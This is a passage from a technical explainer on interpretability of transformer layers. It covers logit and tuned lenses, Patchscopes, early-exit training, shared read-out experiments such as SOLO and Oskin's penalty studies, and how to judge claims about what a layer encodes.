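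The result depends on where the state goes in. Copying it into the layer it came from keeps it in the same frame, but the remaining layers can process it further, so a state that represents France might come out as "Paris" if the second prompt hints at capitals. Copying it into another layer assumes that the two layers share a frame, unless the researcher first applies a layer map. Copying it in after the last layer gives the logit lens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* classifies Patchscopes as a method that shows what one can decode from a state, not whether the model uses it. The patch changes the model's computation on the second prompt, so it can't show what the state did in the first.

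### What a claim about a layer should state

The claim "layer 12 decides the answer" leaves out most of what a reader needs to check it. The reader needs to know which instrument was used, at which token position, and whether it uses the last layer's frame, the layer's own, or one fitted on other text. The reader also needs a control, such as the accuracy with shuffled labels, the reading at h_0, or the same token's rank on prompts where it is the wrong answer. A claim that the model uses the information also requires an intervention, with details of what was replaced, where the replacement came from, and what effect a comparable random replacement had.

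Suppose a model is asked to name the capitals of countries. A linear probe trained on the layer-12 state at the last position identifies the capital for 95% of countries it wasn't trained on, compared with 3% after shuffling the labels. The logit lens doesn't rank the capital first until layer 27. Replacing the layer-12 state with one from a question about another country changes the answer to that country's capital in 80% of cases, compared with 1% when the replacement comes from an unrelated text. These results would show that the layer-12 state contains information that later layers can turn into the right capital. They wouldn't show whether layer 12 computed that information or received it from an earlier layer, or whether the information represents the capital or only the country.

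## Training models whose layers share a read-out

Lenses, layer maps and matched features all work on a model that is already trained. Researchers can also change the training so that several layers use the same read-out. If training had scored the Paris model's intermediate layer through the unembedding, it would have penalized the early Paris state (0,2), which gives Rome 88% probability. Training would have pushed that state towards (2,0), which the logit lens reads correctly.

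### Early exits

Most training of this kind aims to make generation faster. If a token is easy to predict, a model could stop at layer 20 of 36 and output the token it already ranks highest. Researchers call this an early exit. In an ordinary model, an early exit outputs the logit lens's top prediction, so it fails at the same layers as the lens. *AdaDecode* (2025) found that applying the final unembedding to intermediate layers mostly gave low probabilities to the tokens the model went on to generate.

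CALM (Schuster and colleagues, 2022) and LayerSkip (Elhoushi and colleagues, 2024) therefore train intermediate layers to predict through the shared unembedding. In its simplest form, the training loss is

loss = error(p_L) + Σ_ℓ w_ℓ · error(p_ℓ)

where p_ℓ is the logit lens distribution at exit layer ℓ, w_ℓ is that layer's weight, and the error is the usual next-token loss. *AdaDecode* instead freezes the model and trains a separate unembedding for each exit layer. That makes early predictions usable but leaves every layer in its own frame, much as a fitted lens does.

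Early-exit training should make the logit lens more accurate at the exit layers, but only as a guide to the next token. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the country that contains Lyon, the next token is "Paris", so the loss penalises an intermediate layer for representing France along the read-out direction for "France". The training may therefore make answers easier to read but the intermediate steps harder. Running a LayerSkip model on the multi-step questions that Gurnee and colleagues used would test this. Being able to read an answer at one layer also isn't evidence that later layers use it, as *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) points out for models that repeat their layers.

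The layers between the exits can also use their own coordinate frames. Ouro-2.6B must predict through the unembedding at the end of every loop, but Wang and Reid's results suggested that its middle layers still use other directions.

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, estimated the most computation that early exits could save. They let the model stop as soon as a layer's logits were close enough to the final ones, which a real system couldn't know in advance. They also allowed accuracy to fall by up to about five percentage points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Llama2-7B could skip 4.7% of its layers, Llama3-8B 0.2% and Qwen2-7B none. They conclude that newer models are less suited to early exit.

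The trend is not very clear, however. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, newer than all three, could skip 7.3% and had the highest overall score. Qwen2-7B answered only 24% of the questions correctly, about the same as guessing among four options, so its result is weak evidence. Each test also used only 100 prompts.

### A shared read-out in models of up to two billion parameters

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, trained models with 340 million to 2 billion parameters through a shared read-out, again for efficiency. They split a 24-layer transformer into two or four modules and cut the gradient between them, so no module learns from the errors of later ones. Each module except the last learns to predict the next token through

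z_k = τ_k · W̄ · φ_k(h_k)

Here h_k is the module's output, φ_k is a small head with two extra transformer blocks, W̄ is a read-only copy of the model's unembedding, and τ_k is a learned scale. Only the last module's loss changes the unembedding, and the finished model works without the heads.

| Parameters | Perplexity, ordinary training | Two modules | Four modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | 28.04 | 29.05 | 31.19 |
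| 1.3 billion | 21.61 | 22.29 | 23.59 |
| 2 billion | 20.93 | 21.57 | 22.21 |

With four modules, the gap to ordinary training shrank from 11.2% to 6.1% as the models grew. Average accuracy on six other tasks stayed within one percentage point. Cutting the gradients contributes to these differences, so they overstate the harm from sharing a read-out. Sharing helped in this setting. The two-module 1.3-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 22.29 with a shared unembedding, compared with 22.73 when each module learned its own.

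In a smaller experiment, on a model with 40 million parameters, Yin and colleagues tested the effect of the frame itself by giving every module the same unembedding but rotating it randomly and differently for each one. Perplexity rose from 70.1 to 77.4, and from 76.2 to 89.4 when the heads had no extra blocks. They attribute the rise to the residual connection, which carries one module's frame into the next, where the layers have to translate it. This is good evidence that a common frame helps when every module has to predict the next token. The middle layers of ordinary models don't have to do that, so they may benefit less.

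The exits were also far more readable than an ordinary model's intermediate layers. On 27 prompts, the exits of the four-module 1.3-billion-parameter model had perplexities of 28 to 30. The logit lens on the ordinary model had a perplexity of 1,347 at the earliest depth and 46 at the latest. The comparison favours the exits because each has two trained blocks that translate the intermediate representation. On the same prompts, the full four-module model had a perplexity of 27.8 and the full ordinary model had 19.5.

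In the 40-million-parameter models, Yin and colleagues removed the heads and applied the unembedding directly. The top token matched the one from the ordinary model's logit lens at the same depth about 60% to 75% of the time, compared with 10% to 25% for modules trained with private unembeddings. The reference is itself a logit lens reading, so a match doesn't mean the token was right.

### Penalties at every layer

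Oskin trained all the layers of his 12-layer models at once to work with a shared read-out. He tracked perplexity and two benchmarks, LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and BLiMP (preferring a grammatical sentence to a similar ungrammatical one).

His first penalty was the KL divergence between the final distribution and the logit lens distribution, averaged over the layers and multiplied by a strength α:

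penalty = (α / 12) · Σ_ℓ KL(p_L ‖ p_ℓ)

As α increased to 10, the angle between the mid-stack logits and the final logits fell from 75° to 15°. LAMBADA accuracy fell from 0.271 to 0.142, and perplexity rose from 19 to 28. The comparison slightly overstates the drop in accuracy because 0.271 was the best of five usable ordinary runs, which averaged 0.266, but the drop is large either way.

To keep this penalty low, even the first layer must compute the right answer as well as represent it along the shared read-out directions. Many answers take several layers to compute, so the penalty would reduce the model's quality even if sharing those directions did not.

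The second penalty depended only on the angle between each layer's logits and the final logits, after subtracting the average logit from both. Of 15 training runs, eight finished and six produced usable models. Those six averaged 0.258 on LAMBADA with a perplexity of 19.5, compared with 0.191 and 22.0 for the divergence penalty at the same strength. The angle fell to about 13°.

The angle penalty may be easy to satisfy because it hardly depends on which token is correct. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so if the logits have a standard deviation of 2, the logit vector is about 448 long. Raising one token's logit by 10 turns that vector by only 1.3°. A layer can therefore get close to the target by learning which tokens are generally common or rare, without favouring the right one. Measuring how often each layer's top token is correct would show whether the penalty made the layers any more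 readable.

Direct logit attribution became harder to interpret under this penalty. On average, feed-forward blocks together added 9,103 to the answer's logit and attention blocks subtracted 8,113, compared with a feed-forward total of +255 in ordinary models. Oskin argues that attention lowers the answer's logit to cancel the blur it would otherwise cause by averaging predictions from different positions. Alternatively, because the angle penalty ignores length, large, opposing updates may just be an easy way to control direction.

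He also found that the states had fewer effective dimensions, about 14 instead of 25. His measure, the participation ratio, is (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components. It can fall without any direction disappearing. For example, 100 directions with variance 1 have a ratio of 100, and adding one direction with variance 20 lowers it to about 29. So the variance became more concentrated, but the model didn't necessarily lose information.

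Oskin compares this result with early-exit training and warns that benchmarks could miss such a change. But early-exit losses are computed from the predicted distribution, so they are closer to his divergence penalty, and the benchmarks did detect the damage from that penalty.

### Inserted rotations and a prescribed basis

Oskin next tried to impose two phases. Layers 0 to 5 had to keep their logits at 90° to the final logits, and layers 6 to 11 had to keep theirs pointing in the same direction as the final logits. With only a penalty on these angles, six of eight runs failed. He then added a fixed rotation of the hidden state between the two phases. One version mixed all 768 coordinates, and the other gave each pair of neighbouring coordinates a quarter turn, (x, y) → (−y, x), like the turn between the two frames in the Paris example.

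| Training | Usable runs | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 9 | 0.266 | 19.2 |
| Two phases, no inserted rotation | 2 of 8 | 0.237 and 0.161 | 20.6 and 33.0 |
| Two phases, rotation mixing all coordinates | 7 of 8 | 0.257 | 19.3 |
| Two phases, quarter turn in each pair | 9 of 9 | 0.260 | 19.2 |
| Two phases, inserted rotation and prescribed basis | 7 of 8 | 0.265 | 19.5 |

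The inserted rotation clearly didn't harm the models, but it is less certain that it makes training more reliable. If it made no difference, a gap as large as nine usable runs of nine against five of nine for ordinary training would still arise about 8% of the time. The ordinary runs also failed more often than the roughly one in ten that Oskin cites for the same model and text, though that rate covers only the first 5% of training. The standard for "usable" was inconsistent, since the table includes a two-phase run with a perplexity of 33.0, while Oskin excluded an ordinary run at 21.6.

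The rotation also doesn't make the layers comparable. Within the first phase, concept directions still turned by 28.7° per layer, almost the same amount as in ordinary models.

In the last experiment, Oskin drew a random set of perpendicular axes before training and penalised correlations between the coordinates along them at layers 0 to 5. In the trained models, coordinates along these axes were 3 to 28 times less correlated, by his measure, than coordinates along other axes. The difference remained after he removed the five directions with the most variance, so it didn't depend on a few dominant directions. The penalty raised perplexity by 0.4.

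He suggests that models trained with the same axes would be comparable without alignment. The experiment doesn't establish this, because uncorrelated coordinates don't determine which axis each concept uses. The concept of Paris could lie along axis 3 at layer 2 and axis 7 at layer 5, and both layers would satisfy the penalty. Supporting the claim would require training two models with the same axes and checking whether their concept directions match.

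### Making single units readable

Another approach makes individual units easier to interpret. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin replaced ordinary feed-forward units with pairs of values A and B between 0 and 1. These combine as A·B, meaning "both present", and A·(1 − B), meaning "A present and B absent". A penalty on v(1 − v) pushes each value v towards 0 or 1, so that a unit's output can be read as a clear yes or no.

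If this penalty is weighted too heavily, units stop carrying information. The penalty's average equals μ(1 − μ) − variance, where μ is the unit's mean value. A unit that is 1 on half the tokens and 0 on the rest has a penalty of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, but so does a unit that is always 0. Oskin set a minimum variance for each unit to prevent this. By his criteria, 78% of the feed-forward values and 50% of the attention value channels were then close to 0 or 1 and varied with the text.

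We can read what these units detect, but their writes remain unconstrained. Decoding a write in the middle layers still requires a tuned lens. Oskin also reports that tying attention's writes to the vocabulary made the heads collapse into a constant bias towards frequent tokens.

*Through the Looking Glass* changes the non-linear function inside the feed-forward units. If the function always rises with its input, one can read a unit's main inputs from its weights more reliably. But such a unit is always active, so an association added to it affects every token. For readings between layers, Oskin gives each candidate token its own vector at a layer instead of imposing a common frame. He places the token at the same position in many texts and averages the resulting states at that layer.

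The same paper shows why a readability score should be paired with a measure of model quality. One score, which rates how well a unit's weights identify the inputs that drive it, ranged from 33.6 to 38.4 in five usable ordinary models and from 40.7 to 49.2 in three failed ones, so the failed models appeared more readable.

### Is distance from the read-out a defect?

Lys and colleagues treat the distance as a defect caused by leftovers of the current token. Their remedy scales down what the stream carries past a layer:

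h_(ℓ+1) = α · h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

Setting α to zero harmed training, so the experiments used smaller reductions. Reducing the stream at one layer at a time consistently helped only at the first layer. When the location of the reduction was learned during training, it was mostly the last layer. If leftover information about the current token were blocking the change from representing the input to predicting the next token, one might expect the largest benefit somewhere between the first and last layers.

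The gains are also small enough to be noise. Lys and colleagues report one figure per variant, and the learned version raised the LAMBADA score by about half a percentage point. Oskin's five usable ordinary models differed only in their random seed, yet their scores on the same benchmark spanned 1.7 points.

The view that the distance is useful rests mostly on Oskin's work, including his finding that turning attention's value vectors towards the read-out does much more damage than turning them randomly. All his training experiments use models of about 125 million parameters with one basic design. He also applied his reading method to twelve outside models with up to seven billion parameters, but that doesn't test the interventions.

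In a 256-million-parameter model with four modules, Yin and colleagues found that perplexity was 8.6% higher than with ordinary training when the unembedding read the module outputs directly, and 3.7% higher with two blocks in between. This independent result suggests that putting blocks between a state and the read-out helps, although the extra blocks also add computation. *SimReg* (2026) tested a loss based on the similarity of hidden states in a one-billion-parameter model. Gains were negligible at intermediate layers, which the paper attributes to the mixed contextual information they hold. This is only weak evidence here, because that loss doesn't pull states towards the read-out.

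The results from Yin and colleagues support both a common frame and some distance from the read-out, and a model can have both. In the Paris example, every middle layer could represent Paris along (0,1), with only the last layer turning it to (1,0). The middle layers would then be comparable with one another, even though the logit lens would decode them all incorrectly. One could train for this by penalising changes in concept directions between neighbouring layers, without training the middle layers to predict the next token. Comparing such a model with one trained under the divergence penalty would separate the performance lost by sharing a frame from the performance lost by making earlier layers predict the next token.
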